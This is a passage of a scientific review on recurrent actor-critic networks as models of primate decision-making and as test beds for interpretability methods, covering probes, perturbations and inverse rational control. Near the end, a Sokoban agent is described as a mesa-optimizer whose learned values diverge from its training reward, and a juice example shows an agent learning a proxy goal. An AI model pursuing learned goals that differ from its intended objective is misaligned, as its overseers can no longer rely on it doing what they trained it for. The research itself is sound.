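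Kononov and colleagues didn't compare either kind of network with recorded neurons, so their experiment can't show which is closer to a brain. In at least one respect, recordings from animals doing similar tasks were closer to Qian and Pehlevan's networks with resting states than to their oscillating network. Reward training may therefore reveal mechanisms that supervised training misses, but the brain may not use them. Kononov and colleagues credit exploration, but reward and supervised training also have different objectives, so it is unclear which difference matters.

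Small details of a task can also change the dynamics. Kim and colleagues trained some of their reversal networks to keep their output at zero until it was time to choose, much as a monkey has to keep its gaze still. While waiting, these networks held their estimate of a reversal steady, as the monkeys' prefrontal neurons did. In networks trained without this requirement, the estimate kept changing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the reward-trained network of Wang and colleagues showed no such changes within a trial because each trial lasted only one time step.

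### Size and modules

The size of a network can change what it represents without changing its output. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict reward. The networks made no choices, so they were critics without an actor. In the main task, taken from experiments on mice, an odour signals that a drop of liquid will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drop does not arrive on 10 per cent of trials.

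While it waits, the animal can't know whether this is one of those trials. An ideal observer would hold a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state of the task. Just after the odour, the probability that a reward is coming is 0.9. By the time half of the rewards would have arrived, it has fallen to about

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.82

and after 2.8 seconds it is 0. The networks were never trained to compute such beliefs. They learned only from the temporal-difference error

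δₜ = ρₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

where ρₜ is the reward at step t, Vₜ is the network's prediction of future reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the trained networks, this error followed the same pattern as published recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. When the reward always came, the response to it was weaker the later it arrived, and when the reward sometimes failed to come, the response was stronger the later it arrived.

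A linear formula could recover 67 per cent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs from the activity of networks with 50 units, compared with 41 per cent before training. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately and produced the right errors, but their activity contained much less information about the beliefs. This makes sense because the prediction is a single number, while the ideal observer in this model keeps track of 25 probabilities. If a researcher matched a network to dopamine neurons and then looked inside it for beliefs, the result would depend on how many units the network had.

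Decoding is also an unreliable test here because large networks with random, untrained weights contained a good deal of information about the beliefs. A big enough random network produces such varied activity that a fitted formula can extract almost anything from it. Hennig and colleagues got a clearer answer from the networks' dynamics, by measuring how long activity took to return to rest after an odour and after a reward. It should take longer after an odour, because the liquid may come as late as 14 time steps afterwards, while a new odour can follow a reward after 10. Only the trained networks showed this difference, and they did so at every size. So even the smallest trained networks, from which the beliefs could not be fully decoded, partly reproduced the beliefs' dynamics.

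In another task, rewards were small in some blocks of trials and ten times larger in others. An ideal observer would remember the kind of block for as long as nothing new happened. When Hennig and colleagues left the network without input for long enough, its activity drifted to a single resting state, whichever kind of block it had been in. The delays used in training were too short to reveal this, so the network had seemed to have a separate resting state for each kind.

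Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, varied the architecture of complete actor-critic agents on a task that macaques also perform. The monkey sees a target on a virtual plain for 0.3 seconds, then steers towards its remembered location with a joystick. It gets a reward if it stops within 65 centimetres of the target. With no landmarks, it must work out its position from the flow of texture on the ground and its own steering.

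A good navigator combines a prediction based on its last steering command with what it currently sees. For a single quantity such as position, the best combination is

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

K = P / (P + σ²)

where P is the variance of the prediction and σ² the variance of the observation. If the prediction is three times as variable as the observation, K is 0.75, and the new estimate moves three quarters of the way towards what the eyes report.

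In the "holistic" agents, one recurrent module in the actor computed both this estimate of position and the action, and another in the critic computed both the estimate and the value. In the "modular" agents, the actor and critic each had a recurrent module followed by a module without memory. Only the recurrent module could estimate position over time. In the critic, only the module without memory received the chosen action, so the recurrent module could not compute that action's value. Zhang and colleagues also trained the two mixed combinations of actor and critic, each from eight random starting points.

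All the agents learned the task and, like the two monkeys, tended to stop short of the target. Stopping short makes sense for anyone who prefers an earlier reward, so it is little evidence about the architecture. Zhang and colleagues learned more from new conditions, in which they changed how strongly the joystick affected movement or pushed the agents off course. Macaques cope with both changes immediately. The modular agents did comparably well, while the less specialised agents did worse. The modular agents also followed paths more like the monkeys' and weighed prediction against observation in a nearly ideal way.

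This is a reason to look for such modules in the brain. But the comparison with the monkeys covers only behaviour, and a brain without them might perform just as well if it had much more experience of navigation.

### How biological the parts have to be

Zhang and colleagues kept the actor and critic as separate networks. In *A Neural Circuit Framework for Economic Choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2025) criticize the model by Song and colleagues for the same separation and for its gated units. They argue that neither has a clear biological counterpart, which makes the model hard to apply to real circuits. Xiao-Jing Wang is also an author of the paper by Song and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

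Battista and colleagues' own model is a single network without gates. Four fifths of its units only excite their targets, and the rest only inhibit theirs. The actor and the critic are two outputs of the same units. Battista and colleagues used reward to train the network on five kinds of economic choice, including gambles and choices between three goods. Its units developed into the same three groups that researchers have found among neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex.

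These groups had also appeared in Song and colleagues' network, which supports the case for abstraction. They evidently depend on neither gates nor a separate critic, and leaving out the biological detail did not weaken the claim that learning the task is enough to produce them. Kim and colleagues' reversal networks are an even clearer example. They contain only inhibitory units, because networks with both excitatory and inhibitory units needed more memory than the graphics processors had. No cortex has only inhibitory neurons, yet the networks still reproduced much of the prefrontal activity. Cao and Yamins's view that an explanatory model can leave out detail seems right in such cases.

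The argument fails when the claim concerns a detail the model leaves out. For example, Song and colleagues' model can't test whether the value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex help to make the choice, because the units that resemble them are in the critic, which by design can't affect the choice once training is over. Battista and colleagues can at least investigate this question. In their network, the strengths of the input connections store the relative values of the goods, and the recurrent units then compete until one option wins. They therefore predict that synaptic strengths play a crucial part in computing value. Their model is abstract too, since it receives quantities and probabilities as numbers, so it can't show how a brain gets them from coloured squares.

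### Training many copies

A mechanism found in one trained network may be an accident of its starting weights. Networks trained in the same way can perform equally well by different means, which researchers call solution degeneracy. Huang and colleagues measured it by training groups of 50 networks, usually with 128 units each, on tasks such as remembering a signal or keeping track of a position. For each task, they stopped training every network at the same error so that differences in skill wouldn't distort the comparison.

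They looked for differences at three levels. For behaviour, they made the trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they fitted to each network a linear rule, A, that predicts the next step of its activity from the current one. The distance between two networks is then

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖ ‖ has the same meaning as in CKA. In a made-up example with two variables, the activity of one network shrinks by 10 per cent at each step, while that of another shrinks by 10 per cent and also makes a quarter turn. The distance between them is 1.8. If both turn, but in opposite directions, the distance is 0, because a mirror image of one is identical to the other.

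For the weights, Huang and colleagues first reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible:

d = min ‖W₁ − Pᵀ W₂ P‖

where P is a reordering. Without this step, two identical networks would seem different merely because their units were numbered differently.

As mentioned earlier, harder tasks led to more similar dynamics but more varied weights. This effect was much the same whether the team added more signals to track, lengthened the delay before a comparison, or required the network to report the size of a difference as well as its direction. Networks whose internal activity changed more during training showed the same pattern. Larger networks and penalties that favour simpler weight structure reduced the variation at all three levels.

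In these experiments, larger networks agreed more with one another, which complicates Cao and Yamins's suggestion of shrinking the network when the task is simple. Their agreement may come from the training method, though, so it doesn't make them more like a brain. Agreement also depends on the level a researcher examines. Huang and colleagues report that changes that made the dynamics more consistent did not have the same effect on a measure of how activity is arranged across conditions.

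In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, networks that learned to produce four rhythms had mechanisms that were only partly the same from run to run. In nearly every run, the units for theta, the slowest rhythm, formed a fairly independent group. But the three faster rhythms shared units in different ways across runs, and the networks also switched between rhythms in different ways. Only the fairly independent theta group would be a reasonable guess about another system that does the same task.

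Hennig and colleagues' networks show where such variation can come from. In one version of the odour task, the reward always came, so nothing in training determined what the networks should do without it. When the team withheld it, some networks took much longer than others to return to rest. These times varied less in the version with missing rewards, where the timing mattered.

Individual differences between copies can be useful because animals differ too, so a researcher could compare the spread among networks with the spread among monkeys. Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks on all five choice tasks. On average the networks neither sought nor avoided risk, but some were slightly risk-seeking and others slightly risk-averse. There is less evidence about the size of this spread in actor-critic networks, since Huang and colleagues used supervised training. Starting weights strongly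 affected Kononov and colleagues' reward-trained networks, which suggests that the spread could be larger.

### Disturbing the network

Even if every copy has the same pattern of activity, that pattern may not drive the behaviour. In a chain of three units where each sends the next one three times its own activity, a signal of 1 produces activity of 1, 3 and 9, so the last unit accounts for most of the activity. But adding 0.1 to the first unit changes the last unit's activity by 0.9, while adding 0.1 directly to the last unit changes it by only 0.1. Qian and Pehlevan found the same difference between large and influential activity in memory networks that keep their activity low. They also cite experiments on a motor area of the cortex, in which patterns that made up little of the recorded activity had a strong effect on behaviour. Researchers who analyse only the largest patterns could miss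 what causes the behaviour.

Kim and colleagues applied an intervention to their 40 reversal networks. They had first found, in both the networks and the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a weighted sum of activity that tracked the probability that the better option had changed. From one trial k to the next, this reversal activity roughly followed

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + R

where R was usually positive after a missed reward and negative after a reward. In the monkeys, the activity was steady before a trial and began to move when the images appeared. Its starting level helped to predict the rest of its path, with an average error of 13 per cent of the path's amplitude. On 86 per cent of test trials, this prediction was better than one from a model trained with shuffled starting levels.

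These findings are correlational, so the team tested for a cause by pushing the networks' activity up or down along the reversal pattern just before a choice. As a control, they also pushed the activity in random directions. Pushing the reversal activity down made the networks switch to the other option later, and pushing it up on the trials before a switch made them switch earlier. Stronger pushes had larger effects, while random pushes had much weaker ones. This suggests that the reversal activity helps determine the choice in these networks.

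Nobody tested this prediction in the monkeys. Kim and colleagues instead looked at natural fluctuations in the recordings. On the trial before a switch, activity favouring the current choice tended to be lower when the reversal activity was higher than usual, which is consistent with the networks. But a third factor, such as the monkey's alertness, could have changed both. Kim and colleagues say that only perturbation experiments can settle the matter. Earlier experiments that disturbed the medial frontal cortex, or particular types of cell, changed how well animals learned reversals. They show that the cells matter for the task, but they don't show that this pattern of activity does.

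The journal *eLife* rated the findings of Kim and colleagues' study as valuable and its evidence as incomplete. A public review said that more reverse engineering of the networks' own equations would strengthen the work. This request is fair, because a push that changes the choice doesn't reveal which connections carry the effect. The networks are also supervised rather than actor-critics, and Codol and colleagues' results mean we can't assume that reward-trained networks would respond to the same pushes in the same way.

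Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) match units to neurons much more precisely in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons*. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform one. They lie among other neurons that fire only when the monkey acts, so an experimenter can't easily silence one kind without the other. The team therefore built a network of 355 units, one for each neuron recorded in the parietal area AIP and the motor areas F5 and F6. In the experiment, monkeys grasped one of three objects or held still, and also watched a person do the same.

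The team fitted 20 networks, each with different starting weights, to the average firing rates. The correlation between the networks' activity and the recorded activity averaged 0.94. Each unit was excitatory or inhibitory depending on the shape of its matching neuron's spikes. The team then silenced up to a few dozen units at a time and checked how well a classifier could still use the network's activity to distinguish trials that called for grasping from those that called for holding still.

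Silencing inhibitory units did much more damage than silencing excitatory ones. Among the excitatory units in F5 and F6, silencing non-mirror units impaired the decoding of the monkey's own actions more than silencing mirror units did. In AIP, silencing mirror units impaired the decoding of other people's actions more than silencing non-mirror units did. Guglielmi and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two kinds of unit differed between watching and acting. They found a difference in F5 and F6 but not in AIP (p = 0.376), so these results don't show that AIP's mirror neurons are specialised for watching others.

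They haven't tested any of these predictions in an animal, and they describe such selective silencing as currently impossible. Their network also isn't an actor-critic. It had no reward to learn from and no behaviour to produce, so they had to measure the damage with a classifier. A drop in the classifier's accuracy shows that information has become harder to read, but the monkey might still grasp the object well.

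The network has one unit per recorded neuron, but its connections don't necessarily correspond to real synapses. It has roughly 110,000 possible connections, and Guglielmi and colleagues accept that many different sets of weights could reproduce the same recordings. They pooled neurons from three monkeys, so some of the connections join cells that were never in the same brain. Using 20 copies of the network helps rule out results that depend on the starting weights, but every copy lacks the neurons that the electrodes missed. Leaving out unrecorded neurons produced false attractors in other fitted models. Since the effect of silencing a unit depends on its connections, a close fit to normal activity gives only limited support to predictions about silencing.

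The reversal prediction would be easier to test, because it concerns a direction in the activity of a whole population rather than a type of cell. An experimenter could stimulate the prefrontal cortex in a way that lowers the reversal activity, use equally strong stimulation in other directions as a control, and check whether the monkey switches later. It would be worth first making the same changes in activity in reward-trained networks and in networks that solve the task by another mechanism. If all of them switch later, the monkey's response won't distinguish between the mechanisms, and the experimenter should look for a change that affects the two kinds of network differently.

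## Using the network to test interpretability methods

One of the four uses of a stand-in is to test methods of analysis on a network whose contents researchers can check. Researchers can test interpretability methods in the same way. With these methods, they try to infer an AI system's computations from its internal activity.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

The classic test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely, from single transistors up to the circuits that fetch, decode and execute instructions, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation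 of it would look like.

They began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games when removed. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and some games happen to need that circuit while they load. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

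Tuning curves were no more reliable. How often some transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting that brightness.

They also tried Granger causality, which measures whether the past of one signal, X, improves predictions of another signal, Y. In its simplest form the score is

G = log (error variance using the past of Y / error variance using the past of Y and X)

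If X doesn't help, G is 0, and if X reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.8, G is 0.22. Jonas and Kording used a version of this method on the average activity of five parts of the chip. It correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

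Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six underlying signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. This finding is true, unlike the one about Donkey Kong transistors, but it explains very little about how the chip processes information. A neuroscientist who found a similar signal in a brain might well think it showed what the brain was computing.

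Jonas and Kording agree that a microprocessor differs enormously from a brain, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It is small, has one type of transistor, and does the same thing every time. They also concede that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of loading a game. Researchers design laboratory tasks for monkeys to isolate one kind of computation in this way. The simplicity of the random-dot task is therefore an advantage for testing interpretability methods, though it weakens the case for using a network in place of unrecorded neurons. Even a simple task, however, involves attention, vision and movement.

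### From chips to trained networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that trained networks are better test subjects than a chip because they consist of many simple units that add up weighted inputs in parallel, which is roughly how many neuroscientists think of the cortex. She proposes such tests but does not run them.

Lindsay considers a test valid only if the network does not violate the assumptions built into the tool. The network can otherwise work quite differently from a brain. She compares this to studying two animal species that perform the same task. A good tool should work on both and may reveal that they do the task in different ways.

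Lindsay disagrees with Jonas and Kording about whether the researcher should know the answer beforehand. They chose the chip because they knew how it works. She thinks knowing the answer can guide researchers to it and make the tool look better than it is. Artificial test cases also tend to contain the simple mechanisms that people already expect. She would rather start from a trained network that nobody understands, use the tool to form a hypothesis, and test it with experiments on the network.

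Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. Demixed principal component analysis looks for patterns in the network's activity that each depend on one feature of the task, such as the digit or the type of noise. If it finds patterns that depend only on the noise, removing them should help the network recognise digits more accurately.

Lindsay ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best: a result that nobody can interpret, one that gives some intuition but doesn't suggest an experiment, one that does suggest an experiment, and one that the experiment confirms. She wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and to report every result, because otherwise only the successes will be published.

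Even the top grade doesn't prove an explanation correct, because several hypotheses may predict the same result. For example, removing the noise patterns could improve accuracy whether the network normally filters out the noise at that layer or at the next one. Researchers could check the explanation directly in a network whose mechanism is already known, so the two approaches complement each other.

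Neuroscientists have long assumed that sharply tuned neurons are important to what a brain area does. According to Lindsay, several earlier studies tested this assumption in artificial networks and found that the tuning of single units mattered much less than it implies, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

To test whether a method can find an agent's beliefs, a researcher needs an agent whose beliefs are already known. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) built such an agent in *Inverse Rational Control*. Their method, also called inverse rational control, assumes that an agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. It then searches for the beliefs and preferences that best explain the agent's actions.

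The simulated agent forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears inside them at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint, with redder colours making food more likely. The agent can wait, travel or press a button to open a box. Food is worth 1, pressing the button costs 0.3, each of the two steps between the boxes costs 0.2, and resting in the middle earns 0.2. Wu and colleagues gave the agent false assumptions about the food:

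| Chance per time step | In the world | As the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The agent also believed that the colours were more informative than they were.

These assumptions determine what the agent believes at every moment. Let b be its probability that a box contains food, γ the chance that food appears and ε the chance that it disappears. Before the agent looks at the colour, its next belief is

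b_next = b (1 − ε) + (1 − b) γ

When the agent opens box 1, it takes any food there, so b drops to 0. If we ignore the colours, its belief rises over the next three steps to 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44, while the correct values are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37. The agent overestimates the chance of food for eight steps, then underestimates it from the ninth because its belief levels off at 0.67 instead of 0.75. The false assumptions therefore affect when it returns to the box, which an observer can see.

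The agent chooses its actions by a softmax rule, as the actor does. With the setting that Wu and colleagues used, an action worth 0.2 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The experimenter sees the observations o and the actions a, and looks for the parameters θ (the assumed rates, the reliability of the colours, and the costs) that make the actions most probable:

θ̂ = argmax P(a₁, …, a_T | o₁, …, o_T, θ)

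The beliefs are hidden, and in the model they drift slightly at random, so the experimenter has to estimate them along with θ. The experimenter starts with a guess at θ and works out which beliefs the agent probably had at each time step, then adjusts θ to make the agent's actions more probable given those beliefs. The experimenter repeats this process until the estimates settle.

Wu and colleagues estimated the agent's parameters and beliefs from 5,000 time steps of its behaviour. The estimated parameters were close to the true values, and the estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's true beliefs. They attribute the remaining error to the limited amount of data. A second agent, built from the estimated parameters, chose each action about as often as the original did and spent similar amounts of time in each place.

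That last check is weaker than comparing parameters, because different beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. Suppose food is worth 1. An agent that gives food a probability of 0.6 and loses 0.3 by pressing the button expects an immediate gain of 0.3, as does an agent that gives it a probability of 0.7 and loses 0.4. Wu and colleagues describe a mismatch of this kind, in which optimism about the food offsets a higher penalty for pressing. Long recordings help to separate the two, because beliefs change with the colours and the time since the last visit while the penalty stays the same.

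The test was also favourable to the method, because the simulated agent chose its actions by the rule that the method assumes. The experiment shows that the method can estimate the parameters of such an agent, but not how it performs on an agent that follows some other rule. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, 2019) extends the method to continuous movement by using actor-critic training to produce a network that acts well under a range of possible assumptions. This makes the actor-critic part of the tool, but the method still assumes that the animal is rational.

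In the interview *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), Pitkow said that we can't assume animals are rational, though researchers often do. By "rational" he means "optimal but for the wrong model". He suggests that apparent irrationality may disappear once researchers find the right assumptions or allow for the limits of a small brain. But a method that searches for the best-matching rational agent will always return one, even if the match is poor.

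### Looking for the beliefs in the units

In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu, Kwon and colleagues went on to look for the inferred beliefs inside an artificial brain. Pitkow says they trained a neural network on a more general version of the foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour alone, and then analysed its units.

This step requires a linking hypothesis, Pitkow's term for a claim about how activity represents a belief. For example, a neuron's firing might follow a probability or its logarithm. Wu, Kwon and colleagues divide the analysis into encoding (how the activity represents the current belief), recoding (how that activity changes as the belief is updated) and decoding (how the activity leads to an action).

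The recoding test is the most demanding. Suppose the network has just emptied a box, and the rational agent matched to its behaviour expects food to appear with probability 0.2 per step. If the next colour is uninformative, the belief read from the units should move from 0 to about 0.2. Testing encoding alone is weaker, because a decoder can recover some information about beliefs even from Hennig and colleagues' large untrained networks.

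*Rational thoughts in neural codes* reports that the method succeeded at every stage, recovering the network's internal model, its rewards, and the way its activity carried beliefs from one step to the next. The team, quoted in the trade publication HealthExec, says it found neural computations "consistent with that rational model", which leaves open the possibility that other models would also fit.

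Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour also gives researchers a better target to decode from its units. Zhang and colleagues used linear regression to decode their navigation agents' locations from the actor's recurrent units, and took the distance from the true location as a measure of how accurate an agent's belief was. A large distance could mean that the agent's belief was wrong or that the regression decoded it badly. The researchers could tell these apart if they also inferred the belief from the agent's behaviour.

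### Agents with planted goals

A researcher can give an agent a goal by choosing the reward in training. In his December 2023 talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso described a plan to build small models with known rewards inside them and test whether probes, which are small decoders trained on a network's internal activity, could find those rewards. He found it very easy to work out how his first models planned, but he came to think they were unrealistic. He moved on to recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. These networks solve more puzzles if they get extra time before their first move, which suggests they use the time to improve a plan.

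*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test on a network of this kind. The researchers used probes to find representations of where the agent would go and where it would push the boxes. They then changed the activity along the directions the probes had found, to make the agent carry out a plan they chose. As a control, they did the same with probes that had random weights.

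| Success rate of the intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This would earn the top grade on Lindsay's scale, because an intervention confirmed what the probes had suggested. The control is essential because random changes worked nearly a third of the time in most cases, and their success varied widely. The 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore much less impressive than it would be if random changes never worked. The results for the agent's own path are strong in every layer.

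The Sokoban researchers had to discover the plans, since nobody had deliberately put them there. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests explanations that people read, using agents whose goals the researchers chose (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). The researchers train several agents in the same environment, each with a different reward. They show a user a situation and an explanation of the agent's decision, and ask which goal the agent was pursuing. They can mark the answer right or wrong, which is better than asking users whether an explanation makes sense because, as the philosopher Carl Craver warns in a passage Lindsay quotes, the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as the pleasure of misunderstanding.

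However, an agent does not always learn the goal it was rewarded for. Suppose a network is rewarded for choosing juice A, which is always on the left. It can earn every reward by going left, whichever juice is there. If the researcher had labelled the goal "get juice A", a probe that correctly found "go left" would count as a failure. Before using such an agent as a test case, the researcher should swap the juices and see which one it chooses.

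### Testing for brains and testing for AI agents

What the test network has to resemble depends on where the researcher will use the method next. If the method is meant for brains, the network must resemble neurons in whatever the method relies on. Lindsay's example is noise correlation, which measures whether two neurons' responses to the same stimulus vary together from trial to trial. If each response contains some noise that both neurons share and some that is private, the correlation is

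ρ = shared variance / (shared variance + private variance)

Most artificial networks have no internal noise, so researchers have to add it, and their choice of noise determines the result. If they add only private noise directly to the two responses, ρ is 0, and if they add equal amounts of private and shared noise, ρ is 0.5. A network could therefore match a monkey's behaviour and ramping activity perfectly and still be useless for testing this method, while a network with realistic noise might be a good test even if it solved the task in an unusual way.

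If an interpretability method is meant for AI agents, the test network has to resemble the target agent in the respects that the method depends on, which might include how the agent holds evidence. Resemblance to a monkey's neurons adds nothing by itself. Researchers with access to the target agent's internal activity can compare it with the test network directly, whereas those who study a monkey have to judge resemblance from a few hundred neurons.

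The choice of test network matters because a method can give the right answer on one system and a wrong one on another without any sign of trouble. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what a system does to the reward it is maximising. Here the system is a network of n neurons that balances reward against the cost of coding information. If it receives no outside input, its reward for a pattern of activity σ is

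r(σ) = n λ Σᵢ log [p(σᵢ | the other neurons) / p(σᵢ)] + C

where σᵢ is the state of neuron i, λ is the weight on the coding cost and C is a constant that can be ignored.

Suppose two neurons are each on half the time and are in the same state 90 per cent of the time. With λ set to 1 and C left out, the formula gives a reward of 2.35 when they agree and −6.44 when they disagree. This is correct if the network maximises a reward in the way the method assumes. But the two neurons would agree just as often if each copied a third, unrecorded neuron with about 95 per cent accuracy. The formula would then give practically the same reward, although neither neuron would be maximising anything. The method has a version for networks with outside input, but researchers can use it only for inputs they know about.

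AI agents can break the assumptions of such a method in other ways. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and probes their internal activity for goals and plans instead. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a similar limit on a method that recovers what an agent has learned about how its environment works. The method has a guarantee for sufficiently capable agents, but it could miss the knowledge of an agent that understands its environment and still plans badly. A probe might find that knowledge. Testing such a method only on agents that plan well would not reveal this failure.

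## Carrying findings over to other AI agents

A recurrent actor-critic network is itself an AI agent, so researchers can examine it directly to learn how it makes decisions, whether or not a monkey's neurons do anything similar.

A network's resemblance to a monkey's brain matters only for claims that link brains and machines. One such claim is that a mechanism found in both a monkey and a network is likely to appear in other agents trained by reward. Another is that neuroscience can guide the search for mechanisms inside an agent. The boldest is that agents built to resemble brains will be safer or easier to understand.

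### Agents that play Sokoban

Some of the best-understood recurrent agents were developed independently of primate research. One of them plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. One wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters and separate outputs for actor and critic. Its three recurrent layers have units for every square of the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it places on a target, and loses 0.1 at every step.

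When the researchers made the network wait six steps before its first move, it solved an extra 4.7 per cent of the levels. Without a forced wait, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. To test whether the circles gave it extra time to compute, the researchers replaced each one with a wait of the same length. On at least 60 per cent of levels, the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps.

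The team also trained probes to predict what would happen next, then used them to try to change the agent's behaviour.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Success in changing behaviour, average | Success, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

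(The best case counts a success if any of three alternatives works, because pushes that would obviously ruin the level tend to fail.) All three probes predict fairly well, but only the first gives much control. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network has a plan that causes its actions. They found very little evidence inside the network that it searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best.

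*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studied a similar network and found that the decoded plans became more accurate while the agent waited. Tests after every million steps of early training showed that the network began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage when the plans became easy to decode. The paper also reports signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leaves open whether agents in general learn to plan.

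In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each of which is one kind of unit repeated on every square. In 59 of them, activity on a square shows where a box or the agent will go from there. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets, and its recurrent weights extend them one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it. If two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

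Several interventions support this account. When the researchers erased the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing paths both stayed active. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards could solve a 40 × 40 level. Four other networks with different starting weights had the same kinds of channels and connections.

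One result bears on AI safety. The training reward penalizes the agent for every step, but the path channels do not represent path length. The agent still usually takes the shorter path because shorter paths tend to connect first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning, and note that its learned values differ from the reward in harmless ways. Whether the label fits depends on whether extending and erasing paths counts as optimizing. The difference between the reward and the learned values is interesting either way, and the team found it without any neural recordings.

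### A mechanism shared by monkey and network

Suppose that a network and a monkey both settle a choice by letting the two options suppress each other. How likely is a third agent, trained by reward on the same task, to do the same? If all three came from one pool and we knew nothing else, we could use Laplace's rule of succession. After k out of n cases have shown a feature, it gives the next case a probability of

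(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The network alone gives a probability of 2/3, and adding the monkey raises it to 3/4. If 40 networks already share the mechanism, adding the monkey raises the probability only from 97.6 to 97.7 per cent.

The monkey is stronger evidence than one more network would be. Forty networks may agree only because researchers trained them all in the same way. A monkey has different components and a different history, so a mechanism it shares with the networks is more likely to come from the task. This is the best argument for expecting the mechanism in other AI agents, and it is strongest for hard tasks, which have fewer solutions.

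The argument for carrying findings over to other agents only covers those that face a similar task under similar conditions. Wispinski and colleagues' agents stopped building up evidence gradually when they lost their recurrent connections, although the task and the reward stayed the same. The argument also needs a mechanism that someone has found in the monkey, but researchers have usually found only a pattern of activity that appears in both the monkey and the network. Kim and colleagues, for example, raised and lowered the reversal activity in their networks but not in the animals.

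If the target is an AI agent, a second AI agent trained in a similar way is usually a better comparison than a monkey and costs much less to study, but findings still may not carry over. *Prism* (2026) reports attempts to transfer strategies between three agents that had learned Go on a 7 × 7 board. One was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. Another was trained with DQN, which estimates the value of each move and has no separate actor, and the third learned by imitation. The method matches two agents' internal concepts and reuses one agent's strategy with the other's concepts. Only two of the six pairings clearly beat the program GnuGo.

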